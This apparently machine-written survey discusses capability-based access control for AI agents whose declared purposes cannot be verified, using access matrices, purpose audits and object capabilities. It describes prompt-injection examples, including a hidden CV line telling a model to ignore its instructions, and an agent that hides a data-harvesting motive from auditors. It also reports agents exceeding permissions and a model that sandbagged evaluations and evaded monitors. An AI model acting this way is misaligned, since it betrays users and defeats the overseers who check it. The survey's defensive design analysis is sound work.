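# Capability-based access control for AI agents whose stated purpose cannot be verified

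## Access decisions, agents and declared purposes

Access control determines what each program in a computer system may do to objects such as files, mailboxes or network connections. In capability-based access control, a program holds capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify an object and grant the right to use it in specified ways. The program cannot access an object without a capability for it.

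The idea dates from the 1960s and now bears on how to grant access to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as mail, files, a browser or a payment service. An agent chooses its route to a goal as it works. Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that two routes to the same goal may use different resources. Permission for one route need not cover the other, so whoever grants access cannot list in advance exactly what the agent will need. One answer is to ask the agent what it wants access for and grant only the permissions already approved for that purpose. But the agent's statement may be true, mistaken or false, and nobody can check which.

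### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave access control the model that the field still uses. He wrote that protection was originally meant to keep "one user's malice or error from harming other users", whether by destroying their data, copying it without permission or using up the machine's resources. He added that the same reasons hold if one replaces "user" with "program". They apply well to an agent, since the person who runs it cannot vouch for everything it will do.

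The model needs a few terms. A subject is an active party, usually a program. An object is anything that needs protection. A right is a kind of use, such as reading or writing. A table with one row per subject and one column per object then describes the whole state of the system:

| | Mailbox | Notes folder | Newsletter page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | read, write | | |
| Backup program | read | read | read |
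| Page editor | | read, write | write |

An empty cell means no access. If the backup program tries to write to the notes folder, the system looks up the cell, finds only "read" there, and refuses.

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so designers rarely store the whole table. They can store it by column, keeping with each object an access control list of the subjects that may use it. The list for the newsletter page would give the backup program "read" and the page editor "write". This works only if the system knows for certain who is asking. In Lampson's example, program 6389 sends another program the message 31, 45, 9, and the other program receives 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the sender's number, and the sender cannot change it.

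Designers can also store the matrix by row, keeping with each subject a list of the objects it may use and how. Each entry is a capability, which *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts* describes as an identifier for one object together with access rights. A program selects an object by pointing to an entry in its own list. Rows and columns hold the same information at any one moment, but a system that stores columns decides access using the program's identity, while one that stores rows uses a reference the program already holds.

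The matrix does not record why a program requests an object, but Lampson's concept of a "domain" offers a way to represent purpose. Each row of the matrix is a domain, a context in which a program has certain powers, and one program can have different powers in different domains. A purpose profile, the set of permissions approved in advance for one named purpose, amounts to a row that an agent enters by declaring that purpose.

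### How an agent acts, and how text can redirect it

A language model only produces text. To act, it makes a tool call, which is a request to a tool with its arguments filled in. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, explains that the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. The model then reads the result and writes its next request. The model normally chooses which tool to call and when, and the documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled". A permission system can intervene between the request and its execution, because nothing happens until other code acts on the request.

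The results returned to the agent are the weak point because they enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions. Anyone who can write something the agent will read can put instructions there, an attack called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may well do so.

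That title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can eliminate the cause of that attack because a database can keep commands strictly separate from data. A language model has no separate channel for instructions and predicts each fragment of text from all the text before it. Training and careful marking of outside content make injection harder, but David C thinks it may never go away entirely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. He advises putting the main safeguards outside the model, in ordinary code that limits what the system can do.

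Measurements support him. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is a concern for an agent that reads mail all day, since an attacker can keep sending messages. Those models are no longer the newest, but the problem remains. According to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan repeated the competition up to August 2026 and then opened a three-week public bounty for new attacks.

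### An office agent with three profiles

Suppose a small organisation runs one agent for office work. Before it gets any access it must declare one of three purposes, and each purpose opens one profile:

| Declared purpose | Mailbox | Web | Notes folder | Public page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort mail | read | | write | |
| Research | | browse | write | |
| Publish the newsletter | | | read | post |

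Without profiles, the agent would always hold all of these permissions, and an instruction hidden in one email could cause it to post publicly. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same mismatch between permissions and tasks in business software. An organisation may have good reason to let an agent both read and export records, but a user who asks for a summary of recent records has given it no reason to export anything.

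Vendors already propose access by declared purpose. Apelblat, in *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, recommends activating permissions when an agent's "declared intent and runtime context align with pre-approved parameters". He is a co-founder of Token Security, so he has an interest in the idea, but his point is fair. Two agents may call the same cloud service, one to observe and the other to make changes, and a rule based only on identity may give both the same broad access. He does not explain how anyone would detect a false declaration. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public a related question, "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" They also ask, but do not answer, how to set the least access an agent needs when its actions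 are hard to predict, and they leave the first question open too.

The table lists the agent's permissions, which are the actions it may take directly. The agent's authority is wider and covers every effect it can cause, directly or through others. Under "Sort mail" the agent cannot post in public, but it can write a note that somebody later publishes. All three profiles give access to the notes folder, so an agent that declares one purpose after another can achieve more than any single row shows.

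### Four things that people call intent

The office manager is worried about a supplier's prices, and her wish is for whatever would settle that worry. The task she assigns the agent is "sort this morning's mail and note anything about prices". The agent asks for access and declares its purpose as "Sort mail". Its tool calls then come from a computation shaped by its training, her message and every email it has read so far. People use "intent" to mean the wish, the task, the declared purpose or the computation, and they often mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

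The assigned task can differ from what the user wants even without an attack. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, the reviewer Matt Robb found in September 2026 that Meta's Muse agent had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his pickup address. Robb had set the permission to "Always" but believed the agent would still ask him about offers. Meta said it had not breached its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt. On that account, the agent stayed within its permission, but the permission did not match what Robb wanted.

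Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, explain why software cannot test whether an action is what the user wants. A system can check beforehand whether an action would stay under budget or touch only permitted files, and it can confirm afterwards that the action did. But before or after, it can only estimate whether the user wanted the action, because it has no direct access to the user's mind. Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google for purchases by agents, though not to its engineering. The standard cryptographically fixes an amount, a merchant and a time window, which are terms of the assigned task, not the user's intent.

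Zhu and Wang's system works from the request as the user stated it, a classifier's reading of that request, and the part of it that existing policy allows. They exclude the user's mental state because it is unobservable. All three inputs refine the assigned task. The approach also requires the system to receive the user's message through a channel that neither the agent nor the documents it reads can write to. Without such a channel, the agent's declaration may be the only account of purpose that the permission system gets.

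An agent can be properly authenticated and still have no good reason to see the data it requests. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access vendor Immuta, makes this point in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*.

### Three ways to go wrong

In the mildest case, an honest agent makes a mistake. It declares "Sort mail", means it, and then copies a confidential salary list into the notes because the list looked relevant. Such mistakes can reach well past the task. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester remarked that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was tomorrow, and within seconds the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission itself. Mint reports that an internal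 OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service while researching public statistics, after it had trouble finding the information. That model could truthfully have declared "Research". NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting whole datasets.

A hijacked agent also declares its purpose truthfully, but then reads something that changes what it does. The office agent opens an email containing hidden text that tells it to write all account numbers into the notes folder, and it complies. Its declaration was correct when it was made, and the permission system has no signal that it no longer is. The attacker controls some of what the agent reads but does not control the agent directly, so he has to place his instructions where the agent will read them.

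The hardest case is an agent that declares a false purpose from the start. It says "Research" because it wants the web connection, perhaps to send data out. It picks the profile that suits it, words its requests to look ordinary, and can wait. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, separate this agent from a hijacked one because their system relies on tracking where data came from. They assume a hijacked agent follows the attacker's instructions but does not disguise the data it handles. An agent that re-encodes a value to hide its origin defeats that tracking, so they class it as fully adversarial and claim much less protection against it.

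It is uncertain how often agents declare a false purpose. Mint cites a database kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which by May 2026 held 44 incidents of agents clearly acting against their users' intent. In some of them, the agents also tried to avoid detection. The count is a reason to plan for false declarations, but it does not measure how often they occur, because acting against a user is not the same as misstating a purpose to a permission system.

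### What it means to bound an agent

A bound is a stated set of effects that the agent cannot exceed whatever it intends. Write *B* for the stated set, and *E*(*s*) for the effects that the agent brings about if it follows strategy *s*. The bound holds if

*E*(*s*) ⊆ *B* for every strategy *s* open to the agent.

The phrase "for every" covers strategies that are honest, strategies that are careless, strategies that an attacker dictates halfway through, and strategies that begin with a lie, so nobody has to know which one the agent is following.

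Zhou and Zhang use a similar inclusion to test whether a system enforces its policy. The policy must allow every effect that the controls allow. In their example of how easily this fails, a user permits the agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records that correctly, but then issues the agent a credential marked only "may send mail". The mail service finds the credential valid and delivers to Bob.

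Hempel and colleagues provide much of what a bound needs. They run the agent inside a sealed environment and place a monitor at its edge. Every outside effect goes through the monitor, none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and an effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. They call this confinement and claim that it holds even if the agent tries to mislead the monitor about an effect's purpose. They assume that the monitored channels are the only ones, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the company supplying the model does not collude with the attacker. They do not consider covert channels.

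Confinement does not determine which effects the monitor should release. Hempel and colleagues leave unclear cases to a judge, by default another language model, which cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% on a standard set of attacks. The improvement is large, but the rate applies only to those attacks, on agents that do not disguise their data. A bound requires a fixed limit on what the monitor may release, even when a false story misleads the judge.

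A bound on an agent's permissions also does not ensure that the agent does its job. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control framework for agents, gives the example of a user who asks for a good flight and an agent that buys one. Withholding permission to buy prevents the purchase but does not make the agent find a good flight. If whoever wrote the permissions forgot a restriction, the framework will enforce the incorrect permissions as written. Bhatia and Neuman add that stopping an agent can also do harm. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's biometric ID and full bank history. A security monitor halts everything, which keeps the data private but loses the user the deposit.

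An agent may declare a false purpose, and nobody can check it. The limits a permission system can still guarantee, and how tight they can be before the agent stops being useful, depend on whether the system grants capabilities for particular objects or opens a whole profile based on the declaration.

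## Why an agent's purpose cannot be confirmed from what it does

An auditor who tries to infer an agent's purpose from a log of its actions faces a problem that hospitals had long before AI agents existed. The US health privacy rule, HIPAA, lets staff use a patient's record for treatment, payment and a short list of other purposes, so an auditor who sees that a physician opened a record must also find out why. Earlier software for enforcing such rules assumed that someone had already labelled each action with its purpose. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) tried to define what the label means.

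### Purpose as part of a plan

They say an action is for a purpose if the actor chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. Their test case is a physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He sends a patient's record to the practice and says he needed the analysis for a diagnosis, but the referral also earns him money.

A referral can come before a diagnosis without being for the purpose of diagnosis. If an X-ray had already shown the problem, the physician could have diagnosed the patient without the referral. Tschantz and colleagues call an action redundant if the sequence would still reach the goal with that action removed and nothing else changed. They don't require an action to be necessary for the goal, which would be too strict. A physician who must consult one of two specialists doesn't need either one in particular, but he still consults the one he picks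 for the purpose of diagnosis. An action can also be for a purpose that it fails to achieve, since medical tests sometimes fail.

To make this exact they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. It is a tuple

*m* = ⟨*Q*, *A*, *t*, *r*, *γ*⟩

where *Q* is the set of states, *A* is the set of actions, and *t*(*q*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state after action *a* in state *q*. The reward *r*(*q*, *a*) is a number for how well the action serves the purpose, and the discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each purpose has its own reward function over the same states and actions. A strategy *σ* picks one action for every state, and its value from state *q* is

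*V*(*σ*, *q*) = *r*(*q*, *σ*(*q*)) + *γ* · Σ *t*(*q*, *σ*(*q*))(*q′*) · *V*(*σ*, *q′*)

with the sum taken over all next states *q′*. In words, the value is the reward now plus the discounted average of what follows.

Strategies with the highest value are optimal. This requirement excludes most redundant steps, because an extra step delays the reward and the discount shrinks it. It doesn't exclude pointless steps after the last reward, since they don't lower a strategy's value. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action of doing nothing, which earns zero and is final once chosen. They discard an optimal strategy if another optimal strategy uses only a subset of its actions.

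### Auditing the physician

In their model, the X-ray gives the physician a diagnosis at once with probability 0.9. Otherwise he has to send it to his practice, whose test works 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12. They don't specify the discount factor *γ*, so this example uses 0.9. When the X-ray is conclusive, diagnosing immediately is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, discounted to the moment he takes the X-ray. Sending the record to the practice first delays the diagnosis by one step and lowers its value to 0.9² × 12 = 9.72. A physician planning only for treatment would never do this, so a log with a conclusive X-ray followed by a referral proves that the referral was not for treatment.

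If the X-ray was unclear, the referral is the only way to reach a diagnosis, so it is part of the optimal plan for diagnosis. It is also part of the optimal plan for a physician who cares only about profit and earns 9 from each referral. Tschantz and colleagues claim that the same strategy is optimal for both purposes. Their numbers don't support this, because a profit-seeker would also refer patients whose X-rays were clear. But the auditor sees only this patient's case, in which the two physicians act the same way up to the referral.

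In general, the auditor compares the set of behaviours that could have produced the log with the set that an optimal, non-redundant plan for the purpose could produce. If the two sets do not overlap, the actions were not for that purpose.

An algorithm called AUDIT makes the comparison without listing either set, assuming the log records everything. It calculates the best achievable value at every state, then checks the log for actions whose reward plus discounted best future value is zero or less. Such an action is redundant because the actor could have stopped instead. If AUDIT finds none, it builds a copy of the model with a huge penalty for departing from the log, solves it, and compares its best values with the original's. A lower value in the copy means that no optimal plan could have produced the log. The printed version mistakenly reports a violation only if the value is lower at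 every state, when one state should be enough. The final state is worth zero in both models, so the printed version would miss the needless referral after a clear X-ray.

### An export "for billing"

Now suppose an agent declares "billing", gets access to customer records, and exports one. Sending the invoice is worth 10 for billing and closes the task. Exporting the record is worth nothing in itself. A second agent makes the same declaration but wants to harvest customer data. For that purpose an export is worth 5, and an invoice is worth 1 because finishing the job keeps the agent's access. With *γ* = 0.9 the plans come out as follows:

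| Situation | Plan | Value for billing | Value for harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing tool already has the record | invoice | 10 | 1 |
| | export, then invoice | 9 | 5.9 |
| Billing tool lacks the record | export, then invoice | 9 | 5.9 |
| | do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the tool already had the record, the export lowers the value for billing from 10 to 9, and the auditor can rule out billing. If the tool didn't have the record, both agents export it and then invoice, so their logs are identical.

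The harvester can also plan for the audit. If the penalty for getting caught is 6, a needless export followed by an invoice is worth 5 − 6 + 0.9 = −0.1, less than the 1 it gets for invoicing at once. So it exports only when billing requires it, and it now acts exactly like the honest agent in both situations.

An auditor can therefore sometimes prove that an action was not for the stated purpose, but can never prove that it was. Even a log that fits billing perfectly may also fit another purpose, and Tschantz and colleagues consider proof of compliance "practically impossible". When a rule forbids a purpose, the auditor can instead sometimes prove compliance, but never a violation. If no plan for harvesting could have produced the log, the agent obeyed a ban on harvesting, but any other log is inconclusive. Proof that the agent obeyed such a ban rules out only the one motive that the auditor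 thought to model.

They take some comfort that an actor who passes is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. This is less reassuring when data is involved, because a harvester still has the record after the invoice, where the model ends.

Even a "no" from the audit is reliable only if the auditor's model is right and the actor plans well. Tschantz and colleagues admit that people often miss the best plan. Agents often do too, so an honest one may export a record only because it never checked whether the billing tool already had it, and the audit would still flag the export.

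### Several purposes at once

Most actors have more than one purpose, and they sometimes pursue them one at a time. Suppose Yahoo renames a games site for marketing reasons and then notifies its users, including children, though its policy says it won't contact children for marketing. Tschantz and colleagues say the notice is for customer service, because marketing played no part in the decision to send it. An agent could exploit this reasoning by first switching to a billing tool that lacks the customer records, which would make exporting those records necessary for billing.

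An agent with several purposes is usually modeled as maximizing a weighted average of their rewards. Under the table's figures, with no cost for getting caught, an agent that gives harvesting less than about 17% of the weight and billing the rest invoices at once whenever the tool already has the record. A pure billing agent would do the same, so the harvesting motive never appears in the log.

It can be hard to assign a purpose to an action even when everyone knows the motives. In another example from Tschantz and colleagues, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would rather drive, but he only has time to drive to one of them, so he flies to both. The conference's auditor objects that he would have driven to Washington if not for the meeting. His employer sees no reason to pay for a flight to Washington. Judging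 the flights by what he would have done without each purpose would make both flights count as being for both purposes, so the conference would owe him for the New York flight too. Tschantz and colleagues don't resolve this, but they conclude that such difficulties justify rules against conflicts of interest. For example, a hospital can avoid having to determine physicians' motives by forbidding them to refer patients to their own practices or by requiring a second opinion.

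### What Rice's theorem settles

Several recent papers make a stronger claim, that mathematics rules out checking an agent. They rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which covers programs written in a language that can express any computation. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies this to frameworks that let an agent write arbitrary programs and then try to govern the agent by analysing those programs. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no analysis can always decide.

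Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, construct an agent that simulates another program and deletes the system's root directory only if that program eventually stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent will delete the directory could also tell whether any program ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. From this they conclude that static access control can't govern agents. They also note that an agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to look for password-reset links.

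The email example is a good one, but it has little to do with Rice's theorem. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains, the theorem concerns which function a program computes, not how it computes it. Two programs that always behave alike therefore share every property the theorem covers. The honest billing agent and the careful harvester behave alike throughout the model but have different purposes, so the theorem doesn't cover purpose. In this respect the problem is worse than undecidability, because even a gatekeeper who had unlimited computing time and knew everything the agent would ever do couldn't tell the two apart. Bhatia and Neuman also don't base their argument on Rice's theorem. They object that intent has no formal definition, so a check has nothing definite to check against.

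Access control can still work despite the theorem. A permission system doesn't have to predict whether the agent will try to delete the root directory, because it can refuse the call when the agent makes it. It can enforce a refund limit by keeping a running total. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers, never passes a bad program and never rejects a good one. A checker that may reject some good programs can still always answer and never pass a bad one.

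Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what such a gatekeeper can guarantee. Let *P* be the programs that the rules permit and *O* the ones that the gatekeeper has an obligation to admit. It needs a set *A* that it can check, with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The gatekeeper then admits every program it must without admitting any forbidden ones, and never has to classify the rest. One of his examples is a program that tests even numbers above 2 in turn and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The gatekeeper can reject the program or run it with the forbidden operation blocked.

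Cautious rules reject some safe programs. In a set of very small model programs, the crudest rule, which admits only programs that contain no forbidden operation, let through 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A time limit makes every question about a program decidable in principle, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend about the whole time limit on some programs. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Such programs rarely arise by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But an agent that lies about its purpose might deliberately write a program that contradicts the checker, so the random sample offers little reassurance.

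His result is asymmetric in the same way as the audit. Watching a program can confirm that it broke a prohibition, but never that it will obey one. (Checking whether its output depends on a secret is harder still and requires comparing runs.) The cause is different, because his gatekeeper knows the rule and can read the code, and lacks only the computing power to follow the code to the end, while an auditor of purposes lacks the evidence.

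### Signatures and trusted hardware

Since an agent's log can't show its plan, another possible approach is to verify the agent itself. A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed a request. In remote attestation, an isolated part of a processor runs a program and produces cryptographic proof of exactly which code it loaded, so an outsider can confirm that nobody altered it. Some proposals also tie an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of the model's parameters, so that any change to the model invalidates the credentials.

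Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe how an agent can steal data even when every security check works perfectly. A hidden instruction takes over the agent as it reads. The hardware correctly confirms that the right code is running, and a cryptographic proof correctly shows that the agent has valid authority to use the database. The agent then copies the database out. The checks don't prevent this because none of them tests why the agent acts.

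An auditor who knows which code an ordinary program ran can learn a good deal about what it does by reading that code. A language model's code and parameters determine only how it responds to text, and the text changes with every email it opens. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. They also consider contracts that list what an agent must and must not do, with software checking each action. These checks catch violations, but an agent that pursues another objective within the rules passes all of them. They leave open whether cryptography could ever prove intent.

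Attestation is more useful for the component that checks the agent's calls than for the agent itself. One such component is the monitor that Hempel and colleagues place at the edge of their sealed environment. If the component is ordinary code with fixed rules, proving which code ran comes close to proving how it will behave.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If an action's purpose lies in the plan behind it, and the chain of thought is that plan, an auditor could learn the purpose by reading the chain of thought.

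An agent's written reasoning often leaves out part of its plan. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to prompts and checked whether models that used a hint said so. The models did so in well under 20% of cases. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading the reasoning can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out, which is the same limit an auditor faces.

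According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), several researchers have found that a model's written reasoning tends to reflect its real process when a task is too hard to do without it. On other tasks, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Exporting a customer record is easy, and an agent can act on a motive without writing it down.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the company's internal monitors catching it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits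 "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the change a "substantial decrease".

OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, it says that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

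The adversarial tests are close to the case of an agent that declares a false purpose, though they may be a remote worry for most users. Such an agent has a strong incentive to keep any sign of its real purpose out of its reasoning, and it may not need to write anything untrue to do so. The harvesting agent could write "the billing tool lacks this customer's record, so I need to export it", and an auditor who checked would find that the record was missing from the billing tool.

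## Capabilities: authority carried by references to objects

Neither logs nor written reasoning can confirm an agent's purpose, so an access rule that doesn't depend on purpose is useful. Capabilities provide one by making a program's access depend only on the references it holds.

### The list a program runs with

Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966) described capabilities for computers that run many people's programs at once, where one person's mistake can damage another's work. In their design, every computation runs with a list of capabilities, or C-list, which corresponds to a row of Lampson's matrix. An entry for a block of stored data might allow reading only, reading and writing, or running the block as a program. The entry also records whether the computation owns the object and can therefore delete or share it.

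A request such as "write to item 4" works if the program's list has an item 4 that allows writing. Otherwise, the system suspends the program and alerts the computation that set it up. The program cannot even refer to a block that isn't on its list.

Dennis and Van Horn wanted this partly for debugging. A programmer testing new code expects it to go wrong, so the testing tool should run it with a shorter capability list than its own. An operation called "grant" copies an entry into the new program's list, with fewer rights if the tool chooses. For example, the tool can let the program run a block of code without being able to read or change it. The tool can't grant anything it lacks. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one is now called attenuation.

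Some programs need more access than their callers. For example, a routine that many programs use to update shared records must be able to write to those records, but its callers must not. Dennis and Van Horn solve this with a capability that lets a caller start the routine only at approved points. The routine then runs with its own list of capabilities plus whatever the caller passes to it, which *Early Capability Architectures* describes as "one capability parameter". Such a routine is a deputy because it acts for its callers with rights they don't have.

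### How a compiler overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a deputy, in this case a compiler, on a system without capabilities. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file called STAT in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

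One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the file for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler was licensed to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't reject every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't reject every file in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to that directory. Rejecting only BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

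He traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the licence. When the compiler asked to open a file, it couldn't indicate which authority it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, so a request to open BILL on the customer's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection.

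Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that has no key and opens for the right people. The compiler relied on ambient authority when it named a file and the operating system supplied the authority to use it.

In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and for nothing else in SYSX. The customer passes it a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. To destroy the billing records, he would have to pass a capability for BILL, which he doesn't have. Hardy had an interest in this conclusion because he worked for Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS used capabilities, but anyone can check the argument by tracing who holds which capability.

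In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use two ordinary Unix commands to contrast passing names with passing references. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program needs access to all of the user's files because the user might name any of them. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's shell opens the two files and passes the program a reference to each. The program needs only those two references, although Unix still runs it with the user's full authority.

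An agent with a tool that opens any file by name is in the compiler's position, because some of the names it reads come from its user and others from strangers' emails. If the agent works only with capabilities, a file name in an email doesn't give it access to anything. But hidden text can still lead it to misuse a capability it holds. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority lets a deputy avoid confusion but does not guarantee that it will. The deputy must keep track of what each capability is for, and one that tries every capability it holds until a request succeeds is still easy to trick. A language model is poorly suited to this because it takes in its user's instructions and a stranger's text through the same channel.

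### Four ways to obtain a reference

Later researchers developed Dennis and Van Horn's design into the object-capability model. An object in this model consists of code and the references it holds. Objects can affect one another only by sending messages along those references, and a message can itself carry references. Suppose the office manager has a program that sets up the office agent. A program can obtain a reference in four ways:

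- Initial conditions: the manager's program already holds a reference to the mailbox when the system starts.
- Parenthood: the manager's program creates the agent and so receives the first reference to it.
- Endowment: when it creates the agent, the manager's program gives it some of its own references, such as one to the notes folder.
- Introduction: the manager's program holds references to both the agent and the calendar, so it can later send the agent a reference to the calendar.

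A program can get a reference only in these four ways. It can't guess one or look one up by name. Miller and Shapiro summarise the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no reference links two groups of objects, no object can ever introduce a member of one group to a member of the other.

This makes it possible to calculate the most that an agent could ever reach. Each object is a point in a graph, and each reference is an arrow. The calculation starts from the agent and marks every object joined to it by an arrow in either direction, then every object joined to those, until there are none left to mark. Arrows toward the agent count because a program that can send it messages can also send it references. The agent can never reach an unmarked object. The calculation doesn't use the agent's purpose, declared or real. It assumes that the agent and everything connected to it will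 try every possible move, so the result holds for every strategy.

In the office, this calculation marks everything, because the manager's program created the agent and holds references to the mailbox, the notes folder and the public page. The calculation assumes that the program might hand all of them to the agent. A tighter answer requires knowing how some of the other programs behave.

### Permission and authority

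Miller, in *Robust Composition*, his 2006 thesis, makes the difference between a program's permissions and its authority precise. Its eventual permissions, *EP*, are the direct accesses it will ever obtain. Its eventual authority, *EA*, also includes effects it causes through other programs. Calculating either exactly is intractable because both depend on what programs do. An analyst can instead calculate larger sets that are certain to contain *EA*:

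*EP* ⊆ *EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*.

*TA* uses only the arrangement of references, as in the marking procedure. *BA* also uses what the analyst knows about how particular programs behave.

Suppose the office agent can read the mailbox and write to the notes folder. A separate publishing program reads the folder and posts any note marked "newsletter" on the public page. The manager's program makes no further introductions, and the folder stores only text, so no program can pass a reference through it.

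| What the analyst calculates | What the agent can affect or read |
|---|---|
| Permissions it holds now | mailbox (read), notes folder (write) |
| Permissions it could obtain, given how the other programs behave | mailbox (read), notes folder (write) |
| Authority, given how the other programs behave (*BA*) | the same, and the public page through a marked note |
| Authority, assuming nothing about any program (*TA*) | everything in the office |

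The public page is unsafe because the agent can copy an email into a note and mark it "newsletter", but the first two rows make it look safe. A manager who relied on the last row would never accept a dangerous arrangement, but would reject almost any useful one. Miller prefers *BA*, which never allows a dangerous arrangement and often allows a safe one. It also shows where to repair a dangerous arrangement. If the publishing program posted only notes the manager had approved, the agent could no longer publish by itself, though its permissions would be the same.

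*BA* is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of those other programs. A publishing program with twenty lines of code is easy to understand. If a second language model did the publishing, the analyst would have to assume it might post anything.

### Weaker and revocable access

A plain reference gives full and permanent access to its object. Miller and Shapiro note that a program can grant less by creating a second object that controls access to the first. For example, the manager's program might create a mailbox reader whose only operation is to return the text of a message that arrived today. The program keeps the mailbox reference and gives the agent a reference to the reader. The agent cannot delete messages through the reader because the reader contains no code for deleting them.

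Dennis and Van Horn attenuated a capability by leaving rights out of the copy. An object placed in front of another can enforce any rule a programmer can write, including limits by date, sender or number of uses. The programmer also has to check what the object returns, because an agent that receives direct references to stored messages can use them to bypass the rule. A wrapper called a membrane prevents this by applying the same restriction to every reference that passes through it.

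The same technique makes access revocable. In a design that David Redell described in 1974, the manager's program creates a linked pair of objects, a forwarder and a switch. It keeps the switch and gives the agent the forwarder, which passes every message it receives to the mailbox. Using the switch erases the forwarder's link to the mailbox, so the agent can no longer reach the mailbox through it. Any program with which the agent has shared the forwarder loses access too. The agent keeps whatever it has already read, and the design fails if the mailbox ever gives out a direct reference to itself.

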